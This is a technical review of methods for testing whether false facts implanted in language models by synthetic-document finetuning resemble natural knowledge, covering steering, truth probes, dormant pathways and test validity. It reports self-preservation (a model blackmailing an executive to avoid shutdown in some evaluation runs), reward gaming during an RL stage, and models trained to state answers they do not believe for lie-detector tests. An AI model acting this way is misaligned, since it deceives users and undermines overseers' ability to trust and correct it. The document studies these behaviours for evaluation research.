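In the first stage, both copies learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy's training data contained only statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other's gave the same facts in five forms, including "Capital of A: B." and a question with its answer. In the second stage, both copies trained on the same statements about 1,000 new countries. The researchers then tested 300 of the new facts and averaged the results over eight runs.

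| Prompt | Trained first on statements | Trained first on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.000 | 0.977 |

Neither copy had seen the last two prompts in training. The statement-only copy stayed at 0.000 on the list form in the last row even after four times as much second-stage training. After the statement prompt, both copies assigned the right answer about the same probability, so the statement-only copy had learned the facts about as well as the other copy.

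The researchers then steered the statement-only copy at the last token before the answer. They computed the steering direction as the difference between the activations at that position for "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", so it contained nothing about capitals. Adding it raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.921 on the list form and from 0.024 to 0.983 on the colon-ended statement.

A direction from the birth-year experiment worked almost as well on capitals (0.910), and one from the capitals experiment worked on birth years (0.969, compared with 0.971 for the birth-year direction). The direction barely depends on the names in the prompts, since versions built from country names and from people's names had a cosine of 1.000. It seems to encode mainly that the prompt ends in "is". Retrieval of both kinds of fact depended on that signal, which helps explain why the directions transferred.

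Someone who tested only the statement form would have judged the new facts alike in the two copies. The steering comparison should therefore use several prompt forms. This probably matters most for mechanistic edits, which insert a claim as one short sentence, whereas natural facts also appear on the web in tables, headings and quiz questions. The problem may be milder for SDF documents because they are more varied than edits.

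All the facts in the experiment were invented and taught by finetuning, so it doesn't compare implanted knowledge with pretrained knowledge. The copies differed because of training they received before being taught the new facts. The result also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 0.603 on the list form after statement-only training. Adding the average difference between its statement and list activations raised this to 0.993. The score was still 0.944 with the "is" direction removed from that vector, so this model evidently has other ways to access the facts.

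The way a model learns a fact partly determines how it can later retrieve it. In another run, Jang and colleagues kept the training sentences the same but, during training, shifted the activation before each answer towards those of other prompt forms. Without any steering at test time, accuracy on the statement ending in a colon rose from 0.024 to 0.943. Random shifts raised it only to 0.100.

### Steering before and after finetuning

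Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, steered natural facts along truth directions in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the pretrained model, a version finetuned on example conversations, and the final chat model. They measured how far steering moved the model's verdict on false statements by

(P̃ − P) / (1 − P),

where P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and P̃ is the same quantity after steering. A similar formula covered true statements, and a score of 1 means a complete reversal.

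Across six sets of statements, the chat model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88. The pretrained model's direction, applied to the chat model, scored between 0.66 and 0.90, always within 0.04 of the chat model's own. A researcher may therefore be able to compute v in the original model, which lacks the implant, and use it in the finetuned one. Chat training differs from SDF, though, so it would be wise to check first that the vector still works on natural facts. The scores are also averages over many statements, so they don't show how much individual facts vary, which the natural baseline requires.

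Other directions transfer less well from the pretrained model to the chat model. Du and colleagues also computed a refusal direction, which makes a model decline requests. Steering the chat model with its own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request they tried, but steering it with the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

A direction can exist in two models but affect the behavior of only one. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They computed a backtracking direction in Llama 3.1 8B and another in a version finetuned for reasoning. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one made the finetuned model backtrack, but neither made the original model do so. Adding random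 noise also made the finetuned model write "Wait" more often, but the increase was much smaller than with the backtracking direction.

Partial transfer is also common. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning kept 28% of their benefit when transferred between one pair of Llama 3.1 models and 74% between one pair of Qwen2.5 models. So if an implanted fact in the finetuned model responds to steering differently from a natural fact in the original model, the change of model alone may explain the difference. To rule this out, researchers need to steer both kinds of fact in the same finetuned model.

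### Why a vector works on some inputs and not others

Steering results vary a good deal even within one model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looked for what predicts success across datasets and behaviours. Suppose dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in the i-th training pair, and v is the average of these differences. Their directional agreement is

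(1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, v).

Steering worked better when this was high. Unreliability came mainly from pairs that pointed in inconsistent directions, and less from differences in their lengths. The model's behaviour was also harder to change when the two groups of activations overlapped along v.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference in activations and the success of steering. The two findings are compatible, since a large difference can be inconsistent.

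Both studies steered behaviours, but the agreement measure is easy to adapt to single facts. For each fact, it becomes the cosine between v and the activation for the version the model rejects minus the activation for the version it accepts. If natural facts typically score 0.6 and the cake implant scores 0.1, the model distinguishes 450°F from 350°F along some other direction. An odd slope for that implant would then be unsurprising, and the next step would be to find the other direction.

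### The dormant-pathway objection

Steering can also change an answer through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, hold x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0 when the network runs normally, but changing it would change the output.

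When the network runs on x = 1, its hidden units hold (1, 0, 1). Activation patching then copies in the value from a run on x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. One would expect exactly this effect from patching the direction that carries the input, but the third unit, which actually carries it, still holds 1.

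Steering can change the output without the first unit. Adding α to the second unit raises the output by 2α, even though no input ever activates that unit. A difference-of-means vector would not change the second unit, because its value is 0 in every natural run, whereas a vector trained to change the output as much as possible would change it heavily. This is a good reason to use difference-of-means vectors when comparing facts.

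Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that the model should complete with the correct one of two names. They trained a direction inside one MLP, and patching along it removed 47% of the model's preference for the correct name. Patching everything inside that MLP did not reduce the preference. When they kept only the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights can pass on, the effect shrank to 13.5%. Under the same check, the effect of a direction trained on the layer's full activation fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, where anything above 100% reverses the average preference. They consider that location less prone to the problem, and the protocol above applies its vector there.

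They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing doesn't predict where edits succeed. A claim implanted this way might well react unusually to steering.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the unit that determines the output. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would classify the correct direction as an illusion. They see such cases as ordinary in distributed representations.

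Wu and colleagues also call the evidence from real models weak, because the trained MLP direction changed GPT-2's final answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the size of the shift is the better measure, since several components share the task and three shifts of that size would reliably flip the answer. Their point about measurement seems right, but Wu and colleagues' reply does show that failing the check isn't enough to dismiss a direction.

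A large effect isn't good evidence for a direction either. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if other parts move the answer the opposite way. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a task about movie reviews, a direction trained with the usual objective moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation just before the output. Training the direction to match the whole activation's effect removed most such excesses. To compare facts, the researcher can patch in the whole activation from the rejected version of each one and express the steering effect as a fraction of the resulting change in z.

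To make safeguards testable, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed exactly which interventions had depended on them. The interventions included adding a difference of means at up to five times its natural size.

The distance between an altered activation and natural ones was a poor guide to whether an intervention had activated a hidden pathway. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) had shown that common interventions push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that activate such pathways. Among interventions that gave the expected answer, the distance to the nearest natural activation never identified the planted pathways with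 an AUC above 0.62, and on a pronoun task it did worse than chance in every model.

Liu and Chen's own test restricts each MLP neuron in the later layers to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test worked well (AUC 0.82 to 1.00) when the planted pathway drove neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

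In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their range. The figure reached about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only for directions that the researchers chose to avoid the dimensions most likely to hold the real signal. Ordinary difference-of-means steering at moderate strength therefore probably doesn't rely on such pathways often, though the test could miss pathways that keep every neuron in range.

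The comparison of facts can also require the later neurons to stay within their natural ranges. If the slope for implant B then drops from 10 to about 6, while the natural facts' slopes hardly change, implant B's apparent fragility came from activity that the model doesn't show on ordinary text.

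## Deciding which tests are necessary and which can be passed cheaply

A researcher testing an implant has to know which failures rule out the claim they are making, and which tests the implant could pass without resembling natural knowledge. If an implant passes a truth probe and responds normally to steering but fails an adversarial probe, counting two passes against one failure won't show whether it resembles natural knowledge.

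### When a failure rules the claim out

A test is necessary for a claim if failing it rules the claim out. It is supporting if the result only makes the claim more or less likely, and irrelevant if it does neither. The same test can be necessary for one meaning of "represented alike" and only supporting for another, as with the adversarial probe.

1. A model could act on an implanted fact everywhere, even under challenge, while its activations still carry a trace of the documents' odd wording.
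2. An adversarial probe could use that trace to pick out implants as a group.
3. So failing the adversarial probe doesn't rule out that the model treats the fact as true.
4. But implants that a probe can pick out as a group are distinguishable from natural facts by definition, so the same failure does rule out indistinguishability.

The first premise is the one open to dispute. Any internal difference might eventually affect behaviour, but the effect need not be doubt, and Slocum and colleagues explicitly warn against inferring disbelief from a distinguishable representation.

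A test also can't be necessary if natural facts regularly fail it when researchers compare them with one another, because a fact can then fail the test and still be like natural knowledge.

There is some evidence that natural facts are represented in varied ways, and one could object that they are too varied for "like natural knowledge" to mean anything. Ying and colleagues removed four directions in Llama 3.3 70B's activations that carried truth across all their subjects. They could still train probes that worked well on a single subject but did little better than chance on the others. This variety is a good reason to narrow the claim, for example to "like natural facts about cooking", and to choose matching baseline facts, but it doesn't make the failed test necessary.

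A researcher can often fix such a test by moving the pass mark to a level that nearly all matched natural facts reach.

### Four conditions from philosophy

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The conditions apply to a representation together with the tool that decodes it, such as a truth probe, so they need some adapting before they can be applied to a single claim.

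Accuracy requires the decoder to be mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. The cake claim can't count toward this score, because a decoder that correctly reported a belief in 450°F would be marked wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest validating the decoder on true beliefs first and extending it to false ones later. Even then, the test set can include only settled questions, which excludes claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct".

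They also consider asking for reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, which they say might suit models trained on synthetic text. SDF is close to that case, but it is hard to say what a model should reasonably believe about ovens after reading 40,000 documents in favour of 450°F and an unknown number of recipes against it. Accuracy is best used to check the probe before applying it to the implanted claim.

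A probe is coherent if the probabilities it assigns to logically related statements are consistent. If it gives "Cakes bake at 450°F" a probability of 0.80, it should give the negation about 0.20, "Cakes bake at 232°C" about 0.80, and "Cakes bake at 450°F and Paris is in France" no more than 0.80. Researchers can check this without knowing whether the statements are true.

Coherence does not single out belief, because many other properties are coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "believed by most Westerners" and truth in some other possible world. For implanted knowledge, the worrying property is "true in the world that the synthetic documents describe". Readings of that property would be coherent even if the model thought the documents were fiction.

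Uniformity requires the same decoder to work across subjects, so a probe trained on cities should also work on the cake claim. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity among natural facts, because Marks and Tegmark had found different truth directions for plain and negated statements about cities. They call the condition pragmatic because a representation that varies across subjects could still track the truth but would be hard for researchers to read. If the city probe fails on the cake claim, the next step is to check whether it also fails on natural facts about baking.

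The use criterion requires the model to draw on the representation when producing its output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation. Similarly, a researcher could push the activation for the claim that cakes bake at 450°F towards falsehood and see whether the model's code for a smart oven goes back to 350°F.

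Natural facts can also fail this condition. Ying and colleagues found that steering along subject-specific truth directions made the model more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones, but steering along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. So if an implant fails a use test based on the general direction, natural facts may fail that test too.

Some philosophers would not require an internal representation for belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) starts from the interpretationist view, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. The study found that the probabilities models state in words are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for highly capable models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes a similar view,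 on which an explicit representation may be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary.

If that is right, no internal test is necessary to claim that a model treats a fact as true. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief do not require internal representations. They look inside the model because its behaviour gave them little evidence and its internals are easy to inspect. The first reason is weaker for models that act as agents, since their actions can contradict what they say.

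### Which tests each claim requires

The table applies if natural facts pass each test when compared with one another. The "read alike" column is for a truth probe. A claim about a different tool must be tested with that tool.

| Test | Treated as true | Read alike by a truth probe | Indistinguishable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the claim in related tasks and under challenge | Necessary | Irrelevant | Necessary | This is what treating a claim as true means, and identical internals would give identical behaviour |
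| Truth probe trained on other facts | Supporting | Necessary | Necessary | A model can act on a claim that the probe classifies as false |
| Adversarial probe | Supporting | Irrelevant | Necessary | The probe may detect falsity or only a trace of the documents |
| Jacobian lens count of words like "false" | Supporting | Irrelevant | Necessary | A high count suggests disbelief, but a low one can miss doubts |
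| Shared causal locus | Supporting | Irrelevant | Necessary | Facts with different loci can give the same direct answers but differ in multi-step reasoning |
| Overlap of dictionary features | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Necessary | A model can accept two facts that share few features |
| Response to steering | Supporting | Irrelevant | Necessary | A fragile answer may reflect weak belief or an unusual route to the answer |
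| CKA of the whole model before and after SDF | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | The score measures how much the model changed and compares no facts |

Seven of the eight tests are necessary for indistinguishability, so one mistaken failure is enough to wrongly reject the claim. If each of the seven wrongly fails 5% of natural facts and the errors are independent, a natural fact will fail at least one test with probability 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30.

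To keep the overall error rate at 5%, each test could fail only 0.7% of natural facts. The ranking method described earlier would then need at least 139 matched natural facts instead of 19. It is usually more practical to test several implants and see whether they fail the same test as a group.

### Passing because the test is coarse

A pass is only informative if something unlike natural knowledge would probably have failed. In terms of odds,

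odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | alike) / P(pass | not alike).

If 95% of implants that resemble natural knowledge pass a test, and so do 90% of those that don't, passing raises the odds that an implant resembles natural knowledge by a factor of only 1.06. A researcher who thought the resemblance was 50% likely before the test would think it about 51% likely after a pass.

Researchers tend not to measure the second probability. They can estimate it by running the test on claims that ought to fail, such as one implanted with a ROME edit or a false one that appears only in the prompt. The truth probe does badly on this check as a test of lasting belief, since most prompted claims passed the probe.

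### Choosing the recipe with the best score

Researchers usually try several methods of implanting a fact and keep the one that scores best. This inflates the winning score even if all the methods are equally good. Suppose 20 system prompts each have a true success rate of 70%, and a researcher scores each one on 40 questions. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average. On 40 new questions, the same prompt will score around 70%.

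Slocum and colleagues reported the best variation they had found for each of the three implanting methods. For prompting, they used one evaluation to choose the best of 20 prompts and reported its results on many other evaluations, which limits how much the selection inflates those results. The selection strengthens their finding that prompting fails under pressure, because even their best prompt failed. It is a bigger concern for SDF, which they also tuned, because the tuning may have inflated its good results.

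Selection can still be legitimate. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with AI systems that may or may not be aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. The same arithmetic works for implants. Say that 10% of recipes produce deep belief, and that a test passes 90% of deep implants and 10% of shallow ones. A researcher who tries recipes at random until one passes ends up with a deep implant half the time:

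(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

The post acknowledges that real searches aren't random, because people use earlier scores to decide what to try next and aim for the highest score.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that the attempts aren't independent either. The same people think up the recipes and run them on similar models, so each failure is evidence that the remaining recipes are bad too.

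For example, there might be a 20% chance that the fact is easy to implant, in which case half of all recipes work, and an 80% chance that no recipe works. The overall success rate is still 10%, and if the first recipe passes, the chance that it worked is still 50%. But if three recipes fail and the fourth passes, the chance that the fourth worked is only about 16%, so a reader who hears only about the fourth would be far too confident.

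### Training on the score

Training a model to pass a test is different from using the test to choose among finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that if bad models that fail the test lie close to bad models that pass it, training will probably just turn a failing bad model into a passing one. In its example, the chance of getting a good model then stays at 10%.

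The reply is that training on a test can also produce more good models. Suppose that after training every implant passes, so the test no longer distinguishes deep implants from others, but the odds of a deep implant have risen from 1:9 to 2:1. Then 67% of the implants are deep, compared with 50% from selection. So training on a test may or may not improve the implant, but either way the test score is no longer good evidence of success.

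Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result, that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, developers train a weather reporter on questions about temperature, rain and wind, which they can check, and then ask it about sunshine, which they can't. An agent that gives its honest best guess and one that predicts what its evaluators would mark as correct can give the same answers during training but different answers about sunshine.

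The theorem is about what training can guarantee, so it doesn't show that training usually fails. But implanted knowledge has the same gap, because a judge who reads only a model's answers can't reward it for believing the 450°F claim, only for writing as if it did. Internal tests are also vulnerable, since training against tools that read a model's internals can weaken those tools.

### A worked case: training a model to believe its prompt

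Sutradhar and Roger are unusually open about these problems. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, is meant to make one model believe any fact placed in a tag in its prompt, which would avoid training a new model for every implant. The training data include documents about false facts, but also true facts, empty tags and irrelevant facts, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood and otherwise behaves normally.

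Their main metric is the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the tag or prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about new facts, training on 100 facts raised Qwen3-8B's belief rate from 0.09 to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. Adding more documents about the same facts helped much less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate from 0.28 to 0.32.

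The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably inflated the results. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate after 4,000 training facts was about 0.6, compared with 0.76 on the researchers' own test facts. Without the requirement not to cite the prompt, the larger Qwen3.6-27B would have looked like a success. It acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

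The reinforcement learning stage then rewarded this metric directly, with a language model judging each response. Several early attempts found cheap ways to score well:

- One reward gave some credit for indirect references to the prompt. The share of responses that acted on the fact reached 0.95, but on direct questions about new facts, 78% to 93% of those responses cited the prompt.
- Another required at least 200 characters of reasoning. The model learned to meet the limit without reasoning much, and 17% of the responses that earned the reward didn't show genuine belief.
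- With a higher learning rate, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and scored a perfect 1.0.

The final version matched ordinary SDF on some evaluations but did worse under pressure. In the push-back test, a user twice tells the model that reliable sources contradict it. On a set of 80 facts, the untrained model still asserted the fact at the end in 0.6% of conversations, the prompt-conditioned model in 47%, and the version with reinforcement learning in 55%. Models with ordinary SDF kept asserting the fact more often. On questions that presupposed the true fact, reinforcement learning slightly lowered the belief rate.

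One would expect this pattern if the reward had partly taught the model not to mention its source. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may have happened, because the reward penalised any mention of the tag, which could have changed what the model mentions without changing what it believes.

### The Jacobian lens as a separate check

Since the reward had compromised their main metric, they also needed a measure that they hadn't trained on. They used the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. For each layer ℓ, one computes

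J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at token t, and the average runs over many texts, all tokens t and all positions t′ from t onwards. This matrix approximates everything the later layers do. Applying it to an activation and decoding the result as the model decodes its last layer gives

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U converts a final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

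Averaging over texts shows what the activation generally makes the model likely to say, with less influence from the particular context. The paper describes the lens as approximate and incomplete. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

Sutradhar and Roger fitted their lens on 24 short texts and counted how many of its top ten tokens were English or Chinese words related to falsity. The table gives the average count at the end of the tag in layers 16 to 28, before the model has written anything.

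| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False facts from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The prompt-conditioned model showed no more signs of falsity for false facts than for true ones. Finetuning could have made the lens unreliable, but refitting it on each trained model gave the same result.

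In another check, the system prompt contained simple false statements and no tag. The count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Training had therefore made the models generally less likely to flag falsehoods in their prompts, which may explain part of the low count inside the tag.

The lens also isn't completely independent of the training. It measures what the model is disposed to say, and both the documents and the reward discouraged the model from calling the tagged fact false. The count was already near zero before reinforcement learning, so the reward can't have caused the low count, but the documents might have. A low count is good evidence that the model isn't about to express doubt, but weaker evidence that it has no doubt.

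### Rules for held-back tests

At least one test should play no part in choosing or tuning the training recipe, and it should differ in kind from the tests that do. If the researcher has tuned the cake implant on direct questions, the held-back test could be a multi-turn challenge or an unrelated task in which oven temperature matters. The test facts should also come from a different source than the training facts. Once a researcher changes the training recipe in response to a held-back test's result, that test no longer counts as held back and they need another.

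It makes sense to reserve a test close to the intended use. Sutradhar and Roger hoped to use the tag in safety evaluations, so they tried it in a scenario where an email assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Adding a tagged fact that the deployment was real made no clear difference. The 27B model blackmailed in 8 of 120 runs with the fact and in 13 of 120 without it. However, this is weak evidence about whether the model believed the fact, because it already rarely suspected a test.

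The researcher should set the pass mark using the natural facts and the claims that ought to fail, and write it down before implanting the knowledge. The layer, the prompt wording and the rule for discarding ambiguous answers should also be written down beforehand, since the researcher could otherwise choose whichever options gave a favourable result.

Researchers should report every recipe they try, including the failures, with the scores that led to each decision. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the successful recipe was the first one tried or the fourth. Sutradhar and Roger describe their failed recipes in an appendix, which is some of the best evidence on how easily a model can satisfy the metric without believing the fact.

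### When the implant has to validate another tool

An implant should meet a higher standard if it will provide the ground truth for testing another tool. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers using SDF to make lie detectors easier to evaluate. Suppose researchers use SDF to implant the belief that cakes bake at 450°F, then train the model to tell users 350°F. A good detector should flag that answer as a lie if the model believes the implanted claim, but if the implant failed, the answer is honest and flagging it would be a false positive.

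Suppose a researcher prepares 100 such models and the implant succeeds in 80. A detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers will flag 72 + 2 = 74 models. A researcher who assumes that all 100 are lying will estimate the detection rate at 74%, when it is 90%. The same assumption can also lead the researcher to overestimate a detector, since one that responds only to traces of the synthetic documents could flag all 100 models and look perfect.

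The researcher therefore has to confirm the belief without using the detector or anything closely related to it. Using a truth probe to confirm the implant, then using the implant to validate a lie detector built on the same probe, would be circular. The researcher could look at behaviour instead, but a model trained to hide a belief may no longer show it when asked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests choosing beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. For example, some existing models conceal what gender they think the user is, but the belief still affects how they respond. A cake model that tells users 350°F but programs the oven for 450°F would be similar.

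## Checking whether the tests agree

An implant may pass a truth probe, share dictionary features with natural facts and respond normally to steering. It is reasonable to count these three results as confirming one another only if the tests also tend to agree about other implants.

Two tests agree if they rank implanted claims similarly, so that the claims that do well on one test also tend to do well on the other. This agreement should come from how the model represents the claims, but it could arise just because plausible claims do well on every test, or because some claims had 40,000 training documents and others had 2,000.

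### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have the same problem when they measure a trait such as anxiety with both questionnaires and interviews. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two requirements for such measures. Convergent validity requires that different methods of measuring the same trait give similar results. Discriminant validity requires that a measure not correlate too strongly with measures of other traits.

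Campbell and Fiske checked both by measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. An anxiety questionnaire should correlate better with an anxiety interview than with a sociability questionnaire. If it doesn't, the questionnaire scores may mostly reflect how people fill in questionnaires rather than how anxious or sociable they are.

For implants, the trait of interest is how closely the model's representation of a claim resembles its representation of naturally learned facts. The methods include probes, steering and behavioural tests. Other traits that could affect the scores include the claim's prior plausibility, the amount of training, and how readily the model changes its answers in general. A truth probe and a probe for likely text measure different traits by the same method. If implants' truth scores correlate more strongly with their likelihood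 scores than with the model's behaviour under challenge, the truth probe lacks discriminant validity.

### How plausibility can produce agreement

The scores in this table are invented.

| Implant | Prior plausibility | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | High | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | High | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | High | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Low | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | Low | 0.2 | 0.3 |
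| 7 | Low | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 8 | Low | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Over all eight implants, the two tests have a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation is 0 among the four plausible implants and among the four implausible ones. Once we know how plausible a claim is, its score on test A doesn't help predict its score on test B.

A partial correlation removes the effect of plausibility, P:

r(AB·P) = (r_AB − r_AP · r_BP) / √((1 − r_AP²)(1 − r_BP²)).

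Here r_AB is 0.973 and both r_AP and r_BP are 0.986, so the numerator is 0.

Real tests could have a milder version of this problem. Plausibility accounted for about 60% of the variation on most of the tests that Slocum and colleagues ran. If plausibility explains 60% of the variation on each of two tests that have nothing else in common, the tests will correlate at √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.7 would fall to a partial correlation of only 0.25 after controlling for plausibility.

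The amount of training can have the same effect. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in an implant typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and that egregious claims continued to benefit from more documents. If some implants in a set had too few documents to work, any two tests that respond to belief at all will agree across that set.

### Behaviour compared with probe readings

Slocum and colleagues measured the behavioural effects of implants as well as their internal effects. They used three kinds of question to test whether models apply a claim beyond direct questions about it:

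- Downstream tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- Causal implications, such as what safety protocols a commercial bakery needs for its temperatures.
- Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment.

A second model judged whether each response better fit the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Prompted and SDF models both used the implanted claims widely, though they used egregious claims less in the downstream tasks. Mechanistically edited models mostly failed to use the implanted claims.

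When the system prompt told models to distrust their finetuning, belief in the implanted claims fell only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted ones. When the researchers asked SDF models to criticise a text containing their implanted claim, the models usually missed the error, except for the least plausible claims. In debates, SDF models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the universe context.

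The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and increased its reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or forcing it to use a fixed number of tokens. None of these consistently reduced its belief in the claims, with reasoning of up to about 1,200 tokens. One response about cakes mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Models changed position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This might reflect firm belief, but Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they believe.

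The table compares these results with the probe results from earlier sections.

| Implant | Used in indirect tasks | Under challenge | Standard truth probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes, less for egregious claims | Often gives way | Mostly passes | Mostly exposed |
| Mechanistic editing | Rarely | Gives way | Fails | Mostly exposed |
| SDF, after cutoff | Yes | Holds | Passes | Passes |
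| SDF, before cutoff | Yes | Holds | Passes | Three of five pass |
| SDF, subtle | Yes | Mostly holds | Passes | Exposed |
| SDF, egregious | Less often | Often fragile | Weaker | Exposed |

Within SDF, all four tests give their worst results for egregious claims. But the categories are ordered by plausibility, so plausibility alone could produce this agreement.

The disagreements between tests are more informative, because they show that neither probe can replace a debate. Prompted claims pass the standard probe but often fail when challenged. Subtle SDF claims mostly survive challenge but fail the adversarial probe.

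These results can't show whether the tests agree about individual claims, because the adversarial probe used a different model and training recipe from most of the other tests.

Some of the behavioural tests also have problems with discriminant validity. In one, SDF models often abandoned their implanted beliefs when a fictional web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. In the control, the search returned the false account instead, and the unmodified model abandoned its natural knowledge about as readily for most types of claim. The test was therefore largely measuring how much the models trust search results, rather than how deeply they hold the implanted beliefs.

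### Pretending and later use

A model that only pretends to believe a claim should fail a good test of belief. One researcher replicated part of the original SDF work with the false claim that honey spoils quickly, then wrote a system prompt instructing Llama 3.3 70B to pretend the claim was true. The prompted model scored 100% on all four belief measures, which used multiple-choice and open questions. It still scored about 100% when the researcher added to the prompt that the model had been finetuned on something false.

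By contrast, Slocum and colleagues' pretending model did poorly once they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The claims and instructions differed, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. Either way, agreement among several question-and-answer measures is weak evidence of belief, since one instruction to role-play can raise the scores on all of them.

Both studies also tried questions where acting on the false claim would harm the user. A model that is only pretending to believe the claim should be more likely to drop it there. Slocum and colleagues found that, for subtle and before-cutoff claims, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model. The replication used the claim that bleach is a good sports drink. Pretending scored highest, but no method scored above about 20%. However, the replication's finetuned model also did badly on ordinary open questions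 about bleach, so the implant had probably not worked.

Later use of a claim can also change much more than direct answers do when the number of documents stays the same. When Slocum and colleagues used a wider variety of prompts to generate 40,000 documents, models used the claim much more in indirect tasks, but their answers to direct questions hardly changed. Because the claims and the amount of training stayed the same, this is better evidence than a comparison across claims that the two kinds of test measure different things.

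*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a larger gap. It used SDF on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their behaviour on downstream tasks or their answers to loosely related questions. Training on politically liberal or conservative conversations did change models' behaviour on a downstream task that measured gender bias.

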